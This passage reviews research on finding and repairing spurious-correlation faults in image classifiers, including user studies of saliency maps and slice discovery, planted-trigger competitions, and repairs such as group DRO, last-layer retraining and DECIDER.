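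The team used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They trained networks on images in which one class carried an extra signal (a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background). To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that moved to the signal's class. They called a network faulty if this share was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every signal.

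They then compared saliency maps in three ways:

- **Known signal.** They explained the faulty network's predictions for images with the signal, and compared each map with an ideal one that credits only the signal. A high similarity is good.
- **Unknown signal.** They explained images without the signal, using both the faulty network and a normal one. If the two maps are very similar, an engineer who has only such images will probably not notice the fault.
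- **False alarm.** They explained images with the signal using the normal network, and compared the maps with the faulty network's maps and with the ideal map. A high similarity is bad, because the normal network ignores the signal.

The similarity measure describes how alike two pictures look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for dogs and the tag.

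| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty network and ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| False alarm: normal network and ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal: faulty and normal network | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The maps' scores for the tag are almost as high when the network ignores it (second row) as when the network relies on it (first row), and the gradient map's score is slightly higher when the network ignores it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not tell from these scores which network was faulty. The maps separated the two networks better on hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the faulty network and 0.46 for the normal one.

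No method scored above 0.35 with the blurred background, even when the signal was known. A blur, like the sharpness of an X-ray, has no outline for a map to highlight.

### Do the scores for unknown signals support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps do not reveal an unknown signal, but their scores fit this conclusion poorly. They define a method as failing if its maps from the faulty and the normal network are very similar. With the tag, three of the four methods had similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42, which they class as weak. The fourth, Guided Backpropagation, scored 0.64 to 0.75.

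The low scores don't show that the maps are useful either. An engineer usually has one network and no sound copy to compare it with. Two sound networks trained from different random weights may also produce different maps, so a fair test needs the similarity between two sound networks as a baseline. Even if the engineer saw a difference, they would not know that a tag caused it. The conclusion may well be right, but the user study is better evidence for it than these scores.

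The team also tested TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a concept that the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when somebody included them as concepts, but it missed the blur. It gave no false alarm for the normal network. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist had marked the regions that doctors check, such as the finger joints and wrist. When the team compared only the scores for those regions, a statistical test found no difference between the faulty and the normal network, so TCAV would reveal the tag only to a user who already suspected it.

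ACE might avoid this problem by cutting images into segments and using the segments as concepts, so that nobody has to name them. When the team tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Influence functions estimate how much each training image affects the network's error on a test image, and rank the training images accordingly. For a test image with the tag, more of the faulty network's top-ranked training images also had the tag. But the engineer has to choose a test image with a tag and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

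### Two hundred people rate a dog classifier

In the user study, 200 people rated whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The team randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the classifier's predictions alone or with one of three explanations. These are the median ratings.

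| Explanation | Not warned: normal | Not warned: faulty | Warned: normal | Warned: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been warned did not reject the faulty classifier, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the people with TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for users who don't know what to look for.

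The explanations evidently made some people doubt the faulty classifier. People gave it a 4 without a warning or an explanation and a 3 with any of the explanations, and the paper marks those ratings as statistically significant. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated the faulty classifier a point below the normal one, while people without explanations did not. Such doubts might lead an engineer to investigate, but the study only collected ratings and did not test this.

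Some of this doubt may be unrelated to the fault. The influence ranking lowered the rating of the normal classifier to 3 as well, so it seems to have made people warier in general. Because the control group saw no explanation, it is hard to separate this general wariness from a real diagnosis. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which some participants receive uninformative explanations. Those participants predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw no explanation, so even an uninformative explanation can affect judgement.

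### Describing where a network fails

An engineer who distrusts a network still needs to identify what is wrong with it. A company that believes its detector misses stop signs in snow may pay to send cars out to collect snowy photographs, and it wastes that money if the belief is false. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people form correct beliefs about such faults from the output of slice discovery methods.

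They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in everyday photographs and planted no faults. They looked at five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and at the photographs in which the network missed them. Three sources supplied groups of images:

1. Domino, which clusters images by their CLIP embeddings and by the network's mistakes.
2. PlaneSpot, which clusters them by the network's own embeddings and its confidence.
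3. A baseline that picks misclassified images at random.

PlaneSpot returns the clusters with the highest value of

priority = error rate × number of errors

Suppose one cluster has 30 errors in 100 images and another has 8 errors in 10. The first scores 0.3 × 30 = 9 and the second scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the larger cluster ranks first despite its lower error rate.

Each source supplied four groups per object, for a total of 60 groups. The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning or computer vision. Each saw 12 groups of up to 20 images, with a red border around every error. For each group, they wrote down where they thought the network did badly, marked the images that fitted their description, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three people saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

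To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search for images that matched the description, then confirmed the matches by eye. They calculated

gap = accuracy on the object in general − accuracy on images that match the description

and counted the hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They could find at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

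| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Average number of matching images (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

People succeeded twice as often with Domino's groups as with random errors, and this was the only statistically significant difference in correctness. PlaneSpot's success rate fell between the two at every threshold the team chose for the gap. People also found both methods' groups easier to describe than random errors.

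These figures rest on roughly 40 to 50 hypotheses per source. Three people described each group, so the hypotheses are not fully independent, and the true uncertainty may be larger than the standard errors of about 7 percentage points. The team also used CLIP to find the test images. This might favour Domino, which uses CLIP to form its groups, because descriptions of those groups may be easier for CLIP to match.

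Selecting images with CLIP affected the measured accuracy. The network recognised 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all broccoli images, probably because CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher. Johnson and colleagues therefore measured both accuracies in the gap on images that CLIP had selected. Their main findings also held when they made the comparison in two other ways.

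Domino scores much higher here than in its own benchmark, where it identified 36% of the known slices, but the two percentages measure different things. That benchmark tested whether Domino recovered one particular group. Here, a hypothesis counts as correct if it describes any group on which the network does much worse.

### A clear group can still mislead

Earlier evaluations often judged a slice by its coherence, meaning how many of its images fit one description. Johnson and colleagues found no link between coherence and correct hypotheses for Domino and PlaneSpot, even though a coherent group is easier to describe. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit the participant's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

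The way these methods select images may explain this. In an invented example, a test set has 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, and the network misses the giraffe in 20 of them. Its 90% accuracy on the group is good. A method that looks for errors might return 20 of these photographs, including 15 of the misses. All 20 show a giraffe behind a fence and most have red borders, so a careful participant would write "giraffes behind fences". The description fits every image, but the network does not have a problem with fences.

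People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. One group that everybody described the same way showed broccoli on pizza.

Chen and colleagues cite this study to explain that error slices are hard to evaluate because people may define an attribute differently for the same images. Disagreement can also be useful. If three colleagues describe a slice differently, they have three hypotheses, and testing them is safer than acting on the first one.

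Participants could not test their ideas during the study, and several wanted to. One wanted to retrieve other images to see how good the description was. AdaVision offers this kind of search, but it steers the search towards images that resemble earlier failures. Johnson and colleagues suggest also showing counter-evidence. In the invented example, this would be the 180 giraffes behind fences that the network recognised.

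### Choosing a planted fault from a list

Natural errors are hard to study because nobody has a complete list of them or knows their causes. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault makes the network give a particular wrong label when an image has a certain trigger. People can recognise all the triggers, which are small pictures pasted into the photograph, visual styles that affect the whole image, or everyday objects.

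The team mainly tested feature synthesis methods, seven existing and two new. These generate or assemble images that push the network towards a chosen label, so the user doesn't need photographs that contain the trigger. If a method works, its images show something like the trigger.

One thousand crowdworkers saw the resulting images and had to pick the trigger from eight options. Each of the nine methods was tested on 100 people, and another 100 saw the images from all nine together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people find the trigger more than half of the time, and the best result was 49%, according to the report on a later competition. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a 49% success rate would mean that about 42% recognised it, because 0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49.

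Combining all the methods gave the best results overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked for visual styles. Pictures representing individual neurons were less helpful than pictures representing the wrong label, perhaps because a trigger affects many neurons and each neuron also responds to other things. The team tried replacing the crowdworkers with CLIP to save money, but the crowdworkers performed better and more consistently.

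They also tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task. The trigger was already in the image and the map only had to highlight it, but most methods did little or no better than an edge detector. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, had found a similar weakness using planted faults in 36 networks. Only one of the seven methods they tested could reveal the whole trigger. Neither of these saliency tests involved users, so they measure the maps and not how people interpret them.

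### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes other researchers' attempts to improve on the 49%. Each entry supplied ten images or captions for each of the 12 faults, and crowdworkers answered the same kind of multiple-choice questions. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of one of the 2023 methods, which trains an image generator to produce small pictures that cause the wrong label.

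The competition also had a harder task, to name four secret triggers without any options to choose from. All four were everyday objects. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and one named a single trigger.

One of the two fully successful entries, TextCAVs, runs TCAV's test with words instead of example photographs. It uses a linear map to carry each word's CLIP embedding into the network's own space. To pick out the planted fault, it compares the result with an ordinary ImageNet network:

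suspicion = sensitivity of the faulty network − sensitivity of the ordinary network

The invented numbers below are for the class "piano".

| Word | Faulty network | Ordinary network | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stool | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Kettle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Both the faulty network and the ordinary one are sensitive to "stool", because stools often stand next to pianos, so "kettle" is more likely to point to the fault. The subtraction works well for a planted fault, but it would hide a shortcut that both networks had learned from the same photographs. For the bird classifier, an engineer would need a second network that doesn't rely on water.

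Together, methods from the 2023 study and the competition helped people find all the pasted pictures and everyday objects, but visual styles remained very difficult to find. The competition's organisers suggest that current methods may be unable to show style triggers, or that crowdworkers may be unable to recognise them.

### What the three designs can show

| | Adebayo and colleagues | Johnson and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
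|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Planted | Natural | Planted |
| Participants | 200 people of mixed experience | 15 students | 1,000 crowdworkers |
| Their task | Rate the classifier | Describe the failing group | Choose one of eight triggers |
| Is the cause known? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could people raise a false alarm? | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the study's measures, the ratings are closest to a decision about whether to use a classifier. People also rated a normal classifier, so the results can help separate recognizing a fault from distrusting classifiers in general. But a low rating alone does not show that the person found the fault. If a classifier relies on a tag, someone might miss that and still reject it because the map looked blurry.

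Johnson and colleagues asked participants to describe the fault in their own words, then used new images to check whether they were right. This is the most realistic of the three tasks, but it doesn't account for failing groups that nobody described, so the 73% is not the share of the network's faults that people found. It also doesn't establish a cause.

The multiple-choice test identifies the cause precisely, and its large sample makes it good for comparing tools, but it removes much of the work of debugging. The methods were given the wrong label to investigate, one of the eight options was always right, and people never saw a sound network that they might wrongly call faulty. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to create unusually strong links, so they may be easier to find than real ones. The secret triggers in the competition were a stricter test because there were no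 options to choose from, but the people naming them were researchers who knew there was something to find.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

All of these results predate current VLMs and agents, which can propose a fault, generate test images and write up a conclusion. No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether such a system helps people find more real faults in a vision network.

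The closest is a set of interviews by Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*. Eight machine learning researchers and engineers debugged CLIP with a version of SemanticLens that splits its embeddings into named components, using a sparse autoencoder. The tool ranks the components by their contribution to a prediction:

contribution = a × ∂y/∂a

Here a is the component's activation and y is the model's output. The user can then move a slider m between −1 and 1, which changes the activation to

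a′ = a(1 + m)

and run the prediction again. If a component called "woman" has an activation of 3.3, setting m to −1 switches it off and setting m to 1 raises it to 6.6. A user who suspects that CLIP labels a doctor "nurse" because she is a woman can switch the component off and see whether the label changes.

Eight participants looked for two faults. In one task, text written over an image changed the label. In the other, CLIP favoured lower-status jobs for women. Seven participants recognised the first fault and all eight recognised the second. All of them moved from inspecting components to testing their ideas with the slider. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded, not just on whether the explanation seemed plausible.

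These are high success rates, but the participants saw the correct labels and worked with examples chosen to show the faults. Everyone used the tool first without the slider and then with it, so practice could account for some of the improvement, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. The study had no group without explanations. All eight participants corrected both kinds of error, including some who had not identified the fault or the component behind it. A participant could turn components down until the label changed without understanding why the original label was wrong.

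*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on a related question, whether more faithful explanations help people understand a model. The experiment used line graphs of data over time so that the 200 participants could not rely on what they knew about birds or dogs. A simulated AI sorted the graphs into two classes, and a highlight marked the part of each graph it had supposedly used. The highlight overlapped the part it actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new graphs.

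People predicted answers less accurately when the explanations were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did well. Some people predicted the answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. This matters for debugging because an engineer has to identify the pattern to fix it. People's own ratings matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

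*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary programming errors. Programmers found error messages rewritten by a language model clearer and more helpful than the originals, but they did not reliably fix more errors or fix them faster. A fluent explanation of a vision network could likewise seem helpful without helping people find its faults.

Other recent user studies don't measure whether people can find faults. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 crowdworkers to judge the resemblance between generated images and heatmaps of a classifier's attention. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people named concepts and picked out images that didn't belong.

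SAIA, an agent built by Li and colleagues, now writes and tests the kind of hypotheses that students produced by hand in Johnson and colleagues' study. A person still has to decide whether to believe the agent's conclusions and what to do about them. Johnson and colleagues' method could test whether those conclusions help people find faults. Researchers would give some engineers the agent's conclusions and others a random set of errors, then test both groups' hypotheses on new photographs.

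## How are diagnoses and repairs judged?

An engineer who suspects a fault has to show that the diagnosis is right and that the repair improved the network. Researchers often report a single number, usually accuracy after the repair, which combines the answers to four separate questions.

| Question | Common measure | How a method can score well without success |
|---|---|---|
| Did the method find the true fault? | Overlap with a known failing group, such as precision-at-10 | It returns many groups, and the test counts only the best match |
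| Does the explanation reflect the model? | Change in the prediction after removing the named concept | The removal also damages other evidence |
| Did the repair work? | Worst-group accuracy on new images | The network now predicts one label more often |
| Did the repair harm anything else? | Accuracy on every other group, before and after | Nobody tested the group that got worse |

The repair test that Carnemolla and colleagues use for UNBOX's words combines the first question with the third. "Boat" or "pier" might sort the Waterbirds training images into groups nearly as well as "water", so the repair could succeed even if the word doesn't describe what the classifier uses.

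Worst-group accuracy also depends on the number and size of the groups. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 90% on each of ten groups, and each group has 50 test images. The lowest of the ten measured accuracies will typically be about 83% by chance alone.

### A worked repair on 1,000 images

Before repair, the invented classifier correctly labeled 99% of images with the usual background and 40% of those with an unusual one. After repair, it correctly labeled 97% and 80%.

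| Background | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 950 | 99% | 97% | −19 |
| Unusual | 50 | 40% | 80% | +20 |
| All | 1,000 | 96.05% | 96.15% | +1 |

Overall accuracy rises by only 0.1 percentage points, although worst-group accuracy doubles and the answers to at least 39 images change.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on where people will use the classifier. If half of their photographs have an unusual background, the repair raises overall accuracy from 69.5% to 88.5%. If fewer than about 4.8% do, it lowers overall accuracy. The harm from each kind of mistake also matters, since 19 unnecessary biopsies are not equivalent to 20 missed cancers.

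The 80% is also a rough estimate. With 50 images, its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 3 points would take nearly 700 images.

### Planted and natural faults

If researchers plant a fault, they know what the fault is and can count how often a method misses it. But planted faults may be unusually strong or simple. When Hu and colleagues replaced weights with random numbers, for example, the two most heavily damaged networks did no better than guessing.

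Planting a fault doesn't remove a model's other faults. Konforti and colleagues traced some errors on Waterbirds to the predicted size of the bird. A benchmark that accepts only "background" as the diagnosis would mark this explanation wrong even if it were correct.

With natural faults, researchers can test each reported fault on new photographs and calculate what share of the reports is right, but not what share of all the faults a method found, because nobody has the full list. For the same reason, Konforti and colleagues judged the slices that matched no known group only by looking at examples.

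Some tests combine the two. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used a public collection of skin photographs in which nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, show a coloured patch stuck to the skin. The correlation is natural, but the team had to create the missing combination by pasting patches onto 539 malignant images. This test is fair only if the network reacts to a pasted patch as it would to a real one.

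### Adding images like the failures

The most obvious repair is to train on more images of the kind that fail. Singla, Chegini and colleagues tested this in *Data-Centric Debugging* on 160 ImageNet classes that were difficult for 20 accurate models. They collected test images that a ResNet-50 got wrong and split them into 1,031 seed images and 719 held-out images. For each seed image, they retrieved 46 similar pictures of the same class from about 950,000 Flickr search results by comparing DINO embeddings. They then retrained the network with these 47,426 pictures added.

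The retrained network got 29.6% of the held-out images right, compared with 20.2% for a network retrained with the same number of random pictures of the same classes. The original network scored 0% because the team had chosen only images it got wrong, so retraining could not have lowered the score.

A fairer measure also counts the images that the network classified correctly before retraining but gets wrong afterward. The held-out images belong to a larger set of 1,668, and the original network got the other 949 right. The counts below follow from the percentages that Singla and colleagues report.

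| Images added to the training set | Errors corrected (of 719) | Correct answers lost (of 949) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,031 seed images only | 112 | 119 | −7 |
| 47,426 random pictures | 145 | 113 | +32 |
| 47,426 similar pictures | 213 | 97 | +116 |
| The whole Flickr pool | 166 | 217 | −51 |

The seed images make up less than 0.1% of the enlarged training set, yet adding them changed the outcome for 231 test images. Much of this is probably ordinary variation between training runs. Adding similar images still worked clearly better than adding random ones, so the selection helped, though it doesn't account for all of the rise from 0% to 29.6%.

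Adding the whole pool lowered accuracy on ImageNet's own test images for the 160 classes from 62.9% to 49.2%. Singla and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong labels in the search results. Adding the similar pictures instead raised accuracy to 64.6%.

This repair needs no group labels. It also needs no diagnosis, because nobody has to say what the failing images have in common. But the retrieved images may lack that common feature. In a separate test, Singla and colleagues found that retrieved images kept the class of the original much more often than its setting, so a search that starts from a frog in snow may return frogs in ponds.

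### Giving more weight to the worst group

Group DRO, the method from Sagawa and colleagues, changes what training tries to minimise. Standard training minimises the average loss (a measure of error) over all images. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over the weights: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Suppose 95% of the images are in a group with a loss of 0.10 and 5% are in a group with a loss of 1.20. A change to the network would raise the first loss to 0.15 and lower the second to 0.40.

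| Objective | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.155 | 0.1625 |
| Group DRO | 1.20 | 0.40 |

Standard training would reject the change and group DRO would accept it.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, which *ProME* (2026) calls costly or infeasible for large datasets. Even with those labels, its worst-group accuracy varies across datasets. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA, and 74.5% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

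Some methods described as avoiding group labels still use them. JTT trains without them, but *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) points out that JTT needs them for model selection. Engineers usually train many versions with different settings and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, which they can't calculate without group labels.

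### Can a VLM supply the group labels?

A VLM can sort images into groups once a person or another model has named the attribute. Carnemolla and colleagues compare several repairs that use language to infer the groups. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 62.6% / 97.3% | 47.7% / 94.9% |
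| True labels, with group DRO | 89.9% / 91.5% | 90.0% / 93.3% |
| Bias-to-Text | 90.7% / 92.1% | 90.4% / 93.2% |
| LADDER | 92.4% / 93.1% | 89.2% / 89.8% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% / 92.0% | 91.3% / 91.7% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% / 91.0% | 90.0% / 90.9% |

The inferred labels do about as well as the true ones on worst-group accuracy. UNBOX scores 1.3 points lower on Waterbirds, but this means little because two papers' figures for group DRO with true labels on that dataset differ by 1.5 points. Average accuracy differs more. On CelebA, UNBOX matches the true labels on the worst group but loses 2.4 points more in average accuracy, which worst-group scores alone would not show.

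These datasets also suit a VLM, since CLIP can easily recognise a lake or a man's face. Carnemolla and colleagues did not test the repair on medical images, where the attribute might be a scanner's noise pattern that no caption describes. Measuring the worst-group accuracies also requires the true labels.

### Retraining only the head

If the encoder has preserved the bird's bill and the head relies too much on water, a new head may be enough. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR) for this case:

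1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Freeze the encoder.
3. Choose a small set of images with equal numbers from every group.
4. Train a new linear head on their embeddings.

DFR needs group labels only for the small set in step 3. Le and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over five runs.

| Group | Standard training | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
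| Landbirds on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |

The repair succeeds on the bird images, with large gains and small losses. On the skin photographs, worst-group accuracy rises by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch falls by nearly 17. The new classifier would wrongly flag about 22% of those lesions as possibly cancerous, up from 6%.

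Le and colleagues also looked at what the new heads used. For the skin photographs, they gave a weight of zero to 96% of the encoder's features on average. Some of the discarded features responded mainly to patches. But the heads kept others that respond to the lesion when there is no patch and switch to the patch when there is one. A linear head can't separate the two uses of such a feature. (The evidence comes from activation maps, and Le and colleagues allow that the maps themselves may be inaccurate.)

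Another limit is that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They instead retrain the classifier on selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains the head without group labels by giving more weight to images that the original network finds hard. For images of the same class,

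weight ∝ exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With γ = 4, a gull in a forest with p = 0.10 gets about 30 times the weight of a gull on water with p = 0.95. Like JTT, AFR still needs group labels for model selection.

### A repair can work although the diagnosis was wrong

Suppose an engineer notices that the bird classifier fails on dark photographs and collects 500 pictures of gulls in dark forests. Worst-group accuracy rises, but this doesn't prove that darkness was the problem. The new pictures also show waterbirds without water, which may be the only reason they helped. Photographs of gulls in bright forests and on dark lakes would separate the two explanations.

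The skin repair may have worked mainly by balancing the classes, although its purpose was to stop the network relying on patches. If the original network had treated a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless, pasting a patch onto malignant images should have made it miss more of them. It recognised 65.0% with a patch and 64.4% without, so these figures are not evidence that patches caused the missed cancers. A simpler explanation is that only 12% of the training images were malignant. The set for retraining the head had equal numbers from all four groups, so half of its images were malignant. That could explain why the new head did better on both malignant groups and worse on both benign ones.

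Researchers can misjudge why their own methods work, too. In earlier studies, head retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out images came from the same unbalanced source as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that standard training squeezes the embeddings of each class around an average that the largest group dominates, and that held-out images escape this. Their experiments didn't support the idea, because in four datasets the squeezing did not seem to happen within the usual length of training.

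A new head trained on the held-out set raised worst-group accuracy sharply when that set had better group balance than the training set, but was no better than the original head when the balance was the same. Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR, and a variant that balances only the classes, work mainly because they also indirectly balance the groups.

### Penalising attention to irrelevant regions

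Another kind of repair adds an explanation to the training objective. Somebody marks the irrelevant pixels in each training image, and training penalises the network if its saliency map highlights them. With gradient maps, the objective might be

loss = classification error + λ Σᵢ (mᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is 1 for an irrelevant pixel and 0 otherwise, S is the class score, and λ sets the penalty's strength. For the simple classifier with score 2 × beak + 5 × water, the penalty on water is 25λ. Reducing water's weight from 5 to 1 cuts the penalty to λ.

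This approach needs masks instead of group labels. A segmentation model could draw them for birds, but a person would have to decide which parts of an X-ray are irrelevant. A mask also can't isolate a property such as sharpness, which affects the relevant pixels too.

A network can have a low penalty and still rely on the shortcut. In the earlier example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the gradient for water is zero although water accounts for the whole score, so the penalty would be zero too. A cleaner saliency map after such training is weak evidence that the repair worked, because producing that map was part of the training goal. Changing the backgrounds and measuring the predictions again would be a better test.

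### DECIDER: predicting failures by comparing two models

Sometimes an engineer can't repair a classifier in time but can still warn users when it is likely to fail. Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024), in *DECIDER*, do this by comparing the classifier with a second version that should rely on relevant attributes:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists visual attributes for each class, such as "whiskers" and "pointy ears" for a cat.
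2. The second network takes the classifier's early features, processes them through its own later layers, and produces an embedding in CLIP's space.
3. It scores each class by the similarity of this embedding to the class's attributes, using either the average or the highest. Training on labelled images raises the score of the right class.
4. For each new image, DECIDER compares the two models' probabilities.

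The comparison in step 4 is

disagreement = −Σ p ln q

where p is the original classifier's probability for a class, q is the second model's, and the sum covers all classes. DECIDER flags images with high values. It sets the threshold so that the share of validation images it passes is about equal to the classifier's accuracy on them.

With two classes, if the original classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the disagreement score is 2.08. When the models agree exactly, the score is 0.33 if both give 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.69 if both give 0.5 and 0.5. The score therefore measures the original classifier's uncertainty as well as the difference between the models.

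On Waterbirds, DECIDER caught 61% of the classifier's errors, compared with 49% for the best baseline, which uses only the uncertainty of the classifier's output. DECIDER raised no warning on 86% of the images the classifier got right. With the reported correlation between warnings and errors (0.46, where 1 is perfect), these rates imply that the classifier got about a quarter of the images wrong and that roughly 59% of the warnings were right. The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the correlation was 0.53 for DECIDER and 0.51 for the best baseline.

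The results depend on the list of attributes. When Subramanyam and colleagues added five attributes from the wrong class to each list, the correlation on Waterbirds fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Removing five attributes from each list reduced it to 0.33. Both are above the baseline's 0.28. Using CLIP's ordinary zero-shot classifier as the second model worked poorly, which they attribute to differences between CLIP's features and those of the classifier under test.

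DECIDER also explains the original classifier's errors. It adjusts the importance of each attribute in a second model until that model gives the same wrong answer. If the weight on "thin whiskers" has to be lowered before the second model labels a cat as a dog, Subramanyam and colleagues infer that the original gave too little weight to whiskers. They show examples but do not measure whether the explanations are right. DECIDER adjusts only the second model, so the adjustments don't test what the original used. The list also contains only attributes that should matter, so an explanation can be that a classifier gave too little weight to a bird's bill, but not that it relied on the lake in the background.

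### What a convincing evaluation would report

The test images should be new and preferably from a different source. When Singla and colleagues trained a network on the seed images, it got 44% of them right but only 16% of held-out images. New images from the same failing group may still be too similar to the old ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changes the makeup of the minority group, for example by using a different mix of bird species. One repair, PDE, had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's method on the original data, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% after such a change.

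The images used to choose a method's settings can also reveal the fault. An engineer who tunes a method on the balanced Waterbirds validation set benefits from knowing the fault in advance, so Konforti and colleagues replaced that set.

A report should give every group's accuracy before and after the repair, the number of correct answers lost, and results from several training runs. Over five runs in the skin study, the original network's accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same method would differ by more than five points about half the time. Singla and colleagues give one figure per method without a spread, so it is hard to tell how stable the smaller differences between methods are.

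The repair experiments by Singla, Le and Carnemolla and their colleagues compare automatic methods only with one another, not with an engineer who simply looks through the errors. Looking through them might be enough to find a fault as visible as a forest behind a gull. Johnson and colleagues included something similar when they showed people random mistakes, and a fair trial would extend their comparison to repairs. One group of engineers would get the diagnostic tool and another only a folder of misclassified images, with the same hours and the same budget for new photographs. Both groups would write down the suspected fault before attempting a repair, so that the researchers could judge the diagnosis separately from the result. Some engineers should also receive a network without the planted fault, to show how often each approach leads to false alarms.
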